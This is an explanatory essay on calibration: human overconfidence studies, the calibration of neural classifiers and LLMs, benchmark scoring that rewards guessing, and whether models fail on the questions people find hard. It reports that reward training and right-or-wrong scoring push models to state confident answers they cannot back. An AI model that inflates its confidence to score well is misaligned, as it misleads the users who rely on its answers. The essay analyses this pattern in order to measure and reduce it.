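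In the classic experiments, people chose between two answers and then gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they were right. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, for instance, asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People's confidence systematically exceeded their accuracy. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviews the early research. But weather forecasters, who typically had several years of practice at stating probabilities, were quite well calibrated, according to the abstract of the review's 1981 version (reposted by Daily Speculations as *Calibration of Probabilities*, 2023).

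Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and many came to regard it as the main finding of the field.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that statistical artifacts alone could produce most of the hard-easy effect. Some of the effect comes from the ends of the confidence scale. Someone guessing between two answers should state 50%, but the scale goes no lower, so random error can only raise the stated confidence. At 100%, random error can only lower it. Random error therefore looks like overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

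Luck has the same effect, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. If people are always 75% sure and get 75% right in the long run, those who happen to score 70% on a short quiz will look overconfident by 5 points, and those who score 80% will look underconfident by 5 points. A third cause is regression to the mean. Confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, so it tends to fall less than accuracy when questions get harder.

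Juslin and his colleagues also objected to the questions. Someone who assumes that the more famous of two cities is the larger will usually be right, but quiz writers like the exceptions. To test this, the researchers compared sets of questions that someone had picked with representative sets, drawn at random from a defined population such as all the countries in the world:

| | Picked questions (95 sets) | Representative questions (35 sets) |
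|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Right answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident on picked and representative questions, so the overconfidence came almost entirely from lower accuracy on the picked ones. Difficulty didn't explain the whole difference. In harder sets matched so that people got 65% right on each kind, overconfidence was 10 points for picked questions and 5 for representative ones.

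In the representative sets from the researchers' own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After corrections for luck and the ends of the scale, it fell by only 2 points. The 95% confidence interval included both zero and a fall of 4.7 points, so a moderate hard-easy effect could remain. The analysis is good evidence against a general bias on two-choice quizzes, but weaker evidence about the hard and misleading questions that people meet at work, on which they may still be overconfident, whatever the cause.

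The evidence is stronger when people have to give a range. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish three things that researchers had called overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, which they call overprecision. To measure overprecision, researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than 50% of the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, put the figure at as little as 50%, which is still far below 90%.

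The exact figure depends on how researchers ask the question. Moore and Healy report that some methods reduce overprecision but none reverses it. People might also misunderstand what a 90% range is. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* avoids this problem by penalizing errors in one direction more than errors in the other. People who recognized their own uncertainty would shift their guesses well away from the side with the larger penalty. The participants shifted theirs less than they should have, given what they actually knew.

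Moore and Healy also show how a sensible person can overestimate a bad performance. After a quiz, people have only a rough feeling for how they did, so they should combine it with what they expected beforehand:

estimated score = α × expected score + (1 − α) × feeling

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the feeling is less reliable. Suppose people expect 5 out of 10, their feeling is accurate on average, and α is 0.4. On a hard quiz where they score 2, they estimate 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, which is too high. On an easy quiz where they score 9, they estimate 7.4, which is too low. This reproduces the hard-easy effect without assuming vanity or wishful thinking, but it doesn't explain why people's 90% ranges are too narrow.

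### Overconfident image classifiers

Before LLMs, most work on the calibration of neural networks concerned classifiers. Such a network computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ) over all labels

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer classification errors. It recommended a simple repair called temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, chosen on examples held back from training. If a model gives two labels scores of 4 and 0, the first label gets a probability of 98%. Dividing by 2 changes the scores to 2 and 0, and the probability drops to 88%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern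 Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence to suit familiar data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks can still give very high confidence on inputs unlike any in their training data. This happens in networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is made up of linear pieces. Far enough from the training data in a given direction, the input stays within one piece, so the gap between the label scores usually keeps growing with distance. A gap of 4 gives 98% confidence, and a gap of 20 gives almost exactly 100%.

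This result helps explain why older classifiers could label a patch of noise as a bagel with high confidence. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on inputs far from the training data, and test error stayed about the same. Their proof applies to classifiers that assign labels to inputs, and it doesn't show how an LLM will word its confidence in an answer.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

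Researchers can measure an LLM's confidence by prompting it to write a figure such as "90%" or by reading the probabilities it computes for the tokens of its answer. The two measures can differ because the written figure is itself generated text.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make its token probabilities well calibrated. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If a model gives 90% to continuations that occur 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.76. Lowering the probability to 70% reduces the penalty to 0.61, so training pushes the probability towards the true frequency.

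Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, can undo a language model's good calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a more recent account by Xie and colleagues that also attributes overconfidence to training on rewards.

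*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,487 items from an American exam dataset. The models dated from 2022 to 2024 and included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 out of 100 for the larger Llama to 100 for GPT-3.5, and the models stated more than 80 whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities were also very high, with a typical value of 100% for GPT-4, but they gave more information about errors. They were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right, and when it was wrong, the probability was often spread over several options.

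A study of China's nurse licensing exam, *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, shows how little a user can gain from stated confidence. It counted a score of 8 or more as high confidence:

| Model | Wrong answers out of 237 | Wrong answers with high confidence | Right answers with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 86 | 88.4% | 96.7% |
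| GPT-4o | 71 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32 | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 94.3% | 98.5% |

The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was statistically significant for all but DeepSeek, but too small to be of much use. GPT-4o gave low confidence on only five answers, four of which were wrong. Checking those five would be worthwhile but would leave 67 of its 71 errors in place. Low stated confidence is a good warning, as Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* also advises, but high confidence is weak evidence that an answer is right.

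In later tests, models were overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 LLMs, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Their average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging supplied answers, half of which were deliberately false. On easier sets of science and reading questions, all of them except the smallest Llama were underconfident. Psychologists found the same pattern in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

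Michael and colleagues then built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%.

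The average over all margins conceals a large difference between kinds of model:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The reasoning models were almost perfectly calibrated on average and adjusted their confidence much better as the task became harder. At the other extreme, Claude 3 Haiku's overconfidence rose 10 points for every 10 points of difficulty, so its confidence barely responded to difficulty. Luck can't have caused this, because the accuracy comes from life tables rather than a short quiz. Some of the reasoning models' advantage might come from their being newer and stronger in general. LifeEval also tests whether a model can work out a probability for a stranger from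 public statistics, which is easier than judging whether its own memory of a fact is right.

Other studies suggest models are particularly poor at judging their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the user had supplied the answer and as high as 60% when the model had. The distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers generally overlapped heavily.

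*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on a task about guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed consistently between models. In studies that pool several models, confidence can therefore seem to track accuracy merely because more accurate models state higher figures. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relation between confidence and accuracy, but their plots pool models, so this effect could explain some of it. The age task is unusual, though, and a failure there doesn't imply one on arithmetic or medicine.

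### People and chatbots on the same tasks

These results support the belief that models state much the same confidence whether they are right or wrong, at least for some models and tasks. The belief also implies that people's confidence differs more between right and wrong answers. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* by giving people and chatbots the same questions.

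In one study, 502 people predicted the results of American football games over ten weeks, with ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard making the same predictions each week. In another, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars, and two chatbots did so 15 times each. In a third, 164 people had to identify 20 quick sketches, and two chatbots did so 30 times each. Everyone gave a confidence for each answer and then estimated how many they had got right:

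| Task | Answerer | Right | Own estimate afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 0.52 |
| Football games | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 0.55 |
| Football games | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.60 |
| Nine Oscars | People | 3.65 | 4.29 | 0.58 |
| Nine Oscars | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | 5.83 | 0.75 |
| Nine Oscars | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0.58 |
| Twenty sketches | People | 12.38 | 12.87 | 0.79 |
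| Twenty sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 16.07 | 0.76 |
| Twenty sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 14.40 | 0.74 |

People were not generally better than the chatbots at discrimination. Neither group could tell which football predictions would come true, and both did fairly well with the sketches. ChatGPT was significantly better than people on the Oscars. When Cash and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each person separately and averaged the results, people did slightly better than ChatGPT on the sketches (0.83 against 0.77).

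The clearest difference is in learning from experience. Before the task, people expected to get 13.10 sketches right, and afterwards they lowered their estimate to 12.87, which was closer to their actual score. ChatGPT raised its estimate from 13.23 to 16.07. Gemini raised its estimate from 10.03 to 14.40, even though it got fewer than one sketch in 20 right. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on their experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots lack this information.

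Small samples limit the comparison. The average gap between a person's estimate and their real score on the football games was 15.7 percentage points, against 9.4 for ChatGPT. But with about 14 games a week, even someone who knew they had a 60% chance of getting each game right would be off by about 10 points on average through luck. ChatGPT's average gap is therefore about the same as a perfectly calibrated forecaster's. On the Oscars, all 15 runs of each chatbot covered the same nine awards, so Gemini's exact match could easily be a coincidence. These were free chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

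*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) compared experts with LLMs at choosing between two versions of a research abstract. The study measured an LLM's confidence by how much more probability it assigned to one version than the other. Experts and LLMs were both right more often when they were more confident. The study calls this calibration, but under the definitions used here it is evidence of discrimination, because it doesn't show that answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

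*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o changed their confidence less than people do as questions became harder. The models' confidence also changed with the character the prompt told them to play, such as an expert or a layperson, while their accuracy stayed the same. Their confidence therefore can't be purely an estimate of whether the answer is right.

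The user's confidence in an answer is what matters in practice. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared users' confidence in LLM answers with the models' own confidence, measured by token probabilities, and found that the users were more confident. So even when a model's uncertainty is useful, it may not reach the user.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that LLMs produce confident falsehoods partly because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

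Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with pretraining and with facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. They prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know", but then its probabilities would no longer match those of its training text.

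Later training could teach a model to decline such questions. According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is the scoring of the tests that developers compete on. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while declining earns nothing.

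Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing the answer to each of the others. One declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60, with no wrong answers. The other guesses and scores about 64, so it ranks higher despite giving about 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rate "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content.

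They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t along with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right should then answer only if its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − pt − t + pt > 0

p > t

So answering pays exactly when confidence exceeds the threshold. For a model with an 80% chance of being right, the effect is as follows:

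| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Decline |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this practice. They argue that an extra test for made-up answers would have little influence if all the others continued to reward guessing. Stating the threshold also lets a single model do best at every setting, by answering more often when the penalty for errors is small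 and declining more often when it is large.

### When the rule fails

The rule requires a decent estimate of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains and tests models with the same rule on a different scale, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. It notes that the scoring provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately.

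The nursing exam shows what can happen without that knowledge. If a confidence score of 8 means 80%, GPT-4o would have answered 232 questions at t = 0.8 and got 165 right. It would have lost 4 points for each of the 67 wrong answers, for a total of 165 − 268 = −103, whereas declining every question would have scored 0. A model can also decline more often overall without adjusting to the stated threshold, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) separates these two behaviours in open models.

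Training can nevertheless change how often models guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the claim that incentives affect guessing, but showing that benchmark scoring is the main reason commercial models guess would require evidence of how their developers choose rewards.

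Some confident errors have little to do with incentives. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 avoids this error by spelling out the word, which lets it count letters reliably. If V3 had declined to answer, that would only have hidden the weakness. Access to a search engine can also remove some errors, though Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

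They also acknowledge that three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") leave out a lot. If the correct answer is 833, an answer of 834 is penalized as much as 8,330. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. A model can also express doubt in other ways, such as by giving a season instead of a date or by asking what the user means.

The rule further assumes that declining costs nothing, which is often untrue. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in many of Wu and colleagues' medical cases. If a wrong answer costs c points and declining costs a points, answering is better when

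p − (1 − p)c > −a, which is the same as p > (c − a)/(1 + c)

With c = 9 and a = 0, the threshold is 90%, as before. It falls to 80% if declining loses 1 point, and to 40% if declining loses 5. A doctor in an emergency may therefore be right to act on a diagnosis she thinks is probably wrong. A pharmacist who can phone the prescriber should wait even when fairly sure. The penalty for declining is smaller when another person can take over the case, so the same model may need different thresholds in different settings.

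## Whether errors fall on the hard questions

People who can't rely on a model's stated confidence may judge whether to trust its answer by how hard the question looks. A teacher does the same when she assumes that a pupil who can solve equations can also add. This works for a model only if it tends to fail on the questions that people find hard.

Researchers usually measure a question's difficulty for people by the share who get it wrong or by the time a competent person needs. For a model, difficulty is the share of its attempts that fail, and for a group of models it is the share of models that fail. Difficulty alignment is the correlation between the two rankings of the questions, from easiest to hardest. When no two questions tie, the formula is

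ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Take two invented models, F and G:

| Question | People who fail | Failures of model F | Failures of model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 60% |
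| 4 | 60% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 80% |

For both models, questions 1 and 2 swap places, as do questions 4 and 5, so the sum of d² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. But G fails almost half the time on a question that 95% of people get right.

A correlation between how hard people find questions and how often models fail on them can show that models fail more often on the hard ones, but not that they are reliable on the easy ones. Even a correlation of zero can't show that a model's failures are random, because they may still be predictable from its own record on similar questions.

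### Questions that people find hard

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and the openly developed BLOOM series, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city near another city, answered science questions and edited text. The researchers estimated the percentage of people who would fail each question from features such as the number of carries in a sum. As this percentage rose, every model gave fewer right answers. The correlations were high in all cases except BLOOM's additions.

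Models also tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had 16 models attempt software tasks eight times each for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The logarithm of the time a person needed accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the relation in reverse, estimating how long people would need for new tasks from models' results. It notes that METR's times covered 170 tasks and came from people who knew the field but not the particular task.

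The 80% figure describes an average over models from 2019 to 2025, which hides differences between models, so time probably predicts any single model's results less well. Part of the relation may also come from length alone. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks, even if no single step is hard.

Word puzzles avoid this problem because every answer is one word. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 test puzzles in Dutch, each with three clues to different meanings of the same word. One answer is *advocaat*, which can mean a lawyer or a drink similar to eggnog, and is also the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each puzzle. The table shows how often four model settings solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people had solved them. The last column,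 calculated from the others, gives the share of each setting's errors that fell on puzzles none of the three people had solved.

| Model | Nobody solved (43 puzzles) | One person (47) | Two people (53) | All three (57) | Share of errors on puzzles nobody solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% | 38% |
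| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 53% |

If errors fell evenly, 21.5% of them would be on the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved. All four shares are higher, and the more accurate the model, the higher the share. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost three quarters of these puzzles, yet they accounted for more than half of its errors. This is good evidence that models err more often on hard items than on easy ones, at least for this task.

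Three attempts are a rough measure of difficulty, though. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is still a 34% chance that all three people will miss it. The clues also come from Dutch Wikipedia, which the models may have seen in training. Van Noord and Voors found no single cause for the model's success on the puzzles that only it solved. They found that answers common in Dutch news text were easier for both people and models, which may explain part of the alignment.

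The evidence from confusing sentences is more mixed. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 LLMs on seven kinds of sentence. Four were garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misread them, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The question was whether the man hunted the deer, and the answer scored as correct was no. The other kinds included sentences with several nested clauses and sentences with several negations.

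People saw the sentences one word at a time, at two words a second, and had five seconds to answer. They got 28.3% right on average. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the sentences misled people rather than just confusing them. GPT-5 with low reasoning effort got 93.7% right on the other three kinds but only 46.8% on garden-path sentences. High reasoning effort raised the garden-path figure to about 88%. The answer key is debatable, because the sentence leaves open whether the man was hunting the deer, and he may well have been.

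Amouyal and colleagues then ranked the seven kinds by difficulty for people and for each model. The highest correlation between a model's ranking and people's was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini. That is close to perfect, but it is the best result among many models and is based on only seven ranks. It also doesn't measure which sentences of a given kind people and models get wrong.

The same study shows how the similarity between people's and models' errors can disappear. Each confusing sentence had a plainer version, and people did better on the plainer one. Weak models often failed on both versions and strong models often passed both, so neither group showed the difference that people did.

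Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found almost no relation between how hard a question was for people and whether ChatGPT 3.5 got it wrong. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right. It failed on about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, and how hard the questions were for people explained 0.2% of the variation in its results. This is close to the pattern that Schneier and Sanders describe.

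The difference between these results probably comes in part from how widely the questions range in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' sums ran from one digit to 100 digits, and some of METR's tasks take a person over four hours. Almost any system will do worse on the hardest questions in such a range. School mathematics questions are much closer in difficulty, so a model's particular strengths and weaknesses can matter more. The correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 on ARC's coloured grids also come from puzzles of a single type. A model's measured difficulty alignment can therefore change a lot with the set of questions.

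### Questions that people find easy

A model can make more errors on questions that people find harder and still be unreliable on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of low difficulty in which models made no errors, and found almost none. The main exception was GPT-4, whose answers to easy science questions were almost perfect. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. No Llama model got 60% of the easiest questions right on any of the tests, after allowing for guessing.

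However, the "easy" questions were much harder in some tests than in others. People expected 18% of others to fail a three-letter anagram, but they expected about 92% to be unable to name the largest city within 98 or 27 kilometres of a given place. Those were the easier of the paper's sample questions about cities. An error on such a question is hardly absurd, even if the question is among the easiest in its test.

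These models are now outdated. In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the failures persisted into late 2024, but not how often they occurred.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) has much better data on which items people find easy. It uses 58 New York Times Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. Every word must have at least four letters and include one particular letter. The newspaper's figures show how many of 10,000 players found each word. Tuck and Verma gave the same puzzles to Qwen3 models of several sizes, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, with various amounts of reasoning, making 39 configurations in total.

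The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. Some words that most people found were among those that models most often missed:

| Word | Players who found it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% |
| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% |

The models can certainly use the word "data", but they failed to produce it when they had to find words by their letters. Word length also affected models more than people. Players found words of seven or more letters only slightly less often than four-letter words, while some small models found hardly any long words.

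The percentages in the table exaggerate the contrast between people and good models. Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen models, and one of the best of these found only 23% of all valid words, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini at its best. The players could also use hints, so unaided people might have found fewer words. The task was to list as many words as possible, so a miss is an omission rather than a wrong answer.

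Stronger models make fewer errors on easy items, but they still make some. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 4.7% of attempts at the 57 Dutch puzzles that all three people had solved. GPT-4.1, released 15 months earlier, failed on 21.1%.

METR's time horizons are another way to look at easy tasks, if "easy" means quick for a person. A model's 50% horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even from an exact value, a user couldn't work out how often the model fails at a one-hour task.

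The 80% horizon, which METR also reports, helps with this. It is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, so it is shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose that success follows a logistic curve, on which

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)ᵏ

and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, which gives k = ln 4 ÷ ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon). Three invented models with the same 50% horizon of 10 hours can then differ widely on short tasks:

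| 80% horizon | Failures on one-hour tasks | Failures on six-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 hours | 12% | 2% |
| 24 minutes | 27% | 12% |

The wider the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons, the more often it fails on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. Even if a model had a constant chance of a fatal error for each minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be only about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). A ratio well below that suggests that some short tasks are hard for the model for reasons other than their length.

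Both horizons come from a curve fitted to results on software tasks. The curve's form makes failures decline smoothly as tasks get shorter, so it would not show a weakness that affects only one kind of short task.

### Whether the failures are random

ChatGPT 3.5's flat error rate on school mathematics looks random, but the study asked the model each question only once. A model with an 18% chance of failing any question on each attempt could produce the same record as one that always fails the same 18% of questions and never fails the rest. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to repeat the questions and see whether the model fails the same ones again.

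The Spelling Bee results come closer to such a test, because 39 configurations tried each word and many words appeared in several puzzles. "Illicit" appeared in three puzzles, for a total of 117 attempts, and its miss rate of 98.3% means that only two succeeded. Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini made 27 of these attempts, so they found the word at most twice, though at their best settings they found 57% and 68% of all valid words. Independent lapses would be very unlikely to produce so few successes on a common word.

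Tuck and Verma conclude that the failures aren't random, pointing to doubled consonants, as in "illicit", and repeated letters, as in "papa". They hypothesize that models rely too heavily on how likely a letter pattern is in ordinary text. This hypothesis needs more support, because they drew the pattern from ten words they had picked for being extreme. Many valid words contain repeats anyway, since players may reuse letters in Spelling Bee. A better test would compare all words that have repeated letters with all words that don't, at the same length and frequency.

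Some failures vary with small changes in wording that shouldn't matter. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and a right one to "3913 + 92 =". The answer can change even when the wording stays the same. But in their tests, the rate of such lapses rose with difficulty. Models' failures therefore depend partly on what makes questions hard for people and partly on features that people wouldn't think to look for.

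### Where people expect models to fail

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge a model's difficulties by their own. In their formula,

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the model

where λ lies between 0 and 1. If 80% of people fail a question and the model fails it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5 would expect the model to fail half the time.

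In one experiment, 911 people each solved ten of the mathematics questions and predicted how likely ChatGPT was to get each one right. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. The first group's average prediction was 80%, close to ChatGPT's real score of 82%. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and about 65% on the hardest, when its real accuracy was much the same throughout.

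In a second part of the experiment, people saw one of ChatGPT's answers to another question and could revise their prediction. They raised their expectations more after a correct answer if the question was hard for people, and lowered them more after a wrong answer if it was easy. If one question's human failure rate was 80 percentage points higher than another's, a correct answer to it was estimated to raise expectations by about 13 points more. This is a sensible way to judge a pupil, since one who fails at simple addition will probably struggle with algebra. But ChatGPT's success didn't depend on how hard questions were for people, so that difficulty shouldn't have affected the revisions.

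Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such inferences across 79 subjects and tasks, from law to logic puzzles. People estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change them. A wrong answer was more likely to change people's estimates than a right one.

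The inferences were regular enough for a small language model, BERT, to predict which examples would change people's minds. Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to stand in for people and compared its expectations with the answers of eight LLMs. They scored each expectation b, a probability of success, as follows:

score = b if the LLM was right, and α × (1 − b) if it was wrong

A larger α represents a user to whom mistakes matter more, and who therefore uses the LLM only when more certain that it will succeed. Of the eight LLMs, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a user who requires 50% confidence but worst for one who requires 99%, because people would expect it to succeed on questions that it got wrong. In another example of a mismatch, Llama 2 answered an economics calculation correctly but failed at basic arithmetic, though people who saw the first answer became more confident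 that it would get the arithmetic right.

The result for costly mistakes is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, Alpaca, scored 0.392. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in the answers that turned out wrong, and that confidence was only about two points higher for GPT-4. The researchers also divided each score by the highest total the model's own answers allowed, so the score does not reflect that GPT-4 made fewer errors. A user who relied equally on both models would get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. The study supports the claim that people misjudge where capable models fail, but not that such models are worse to use overall.

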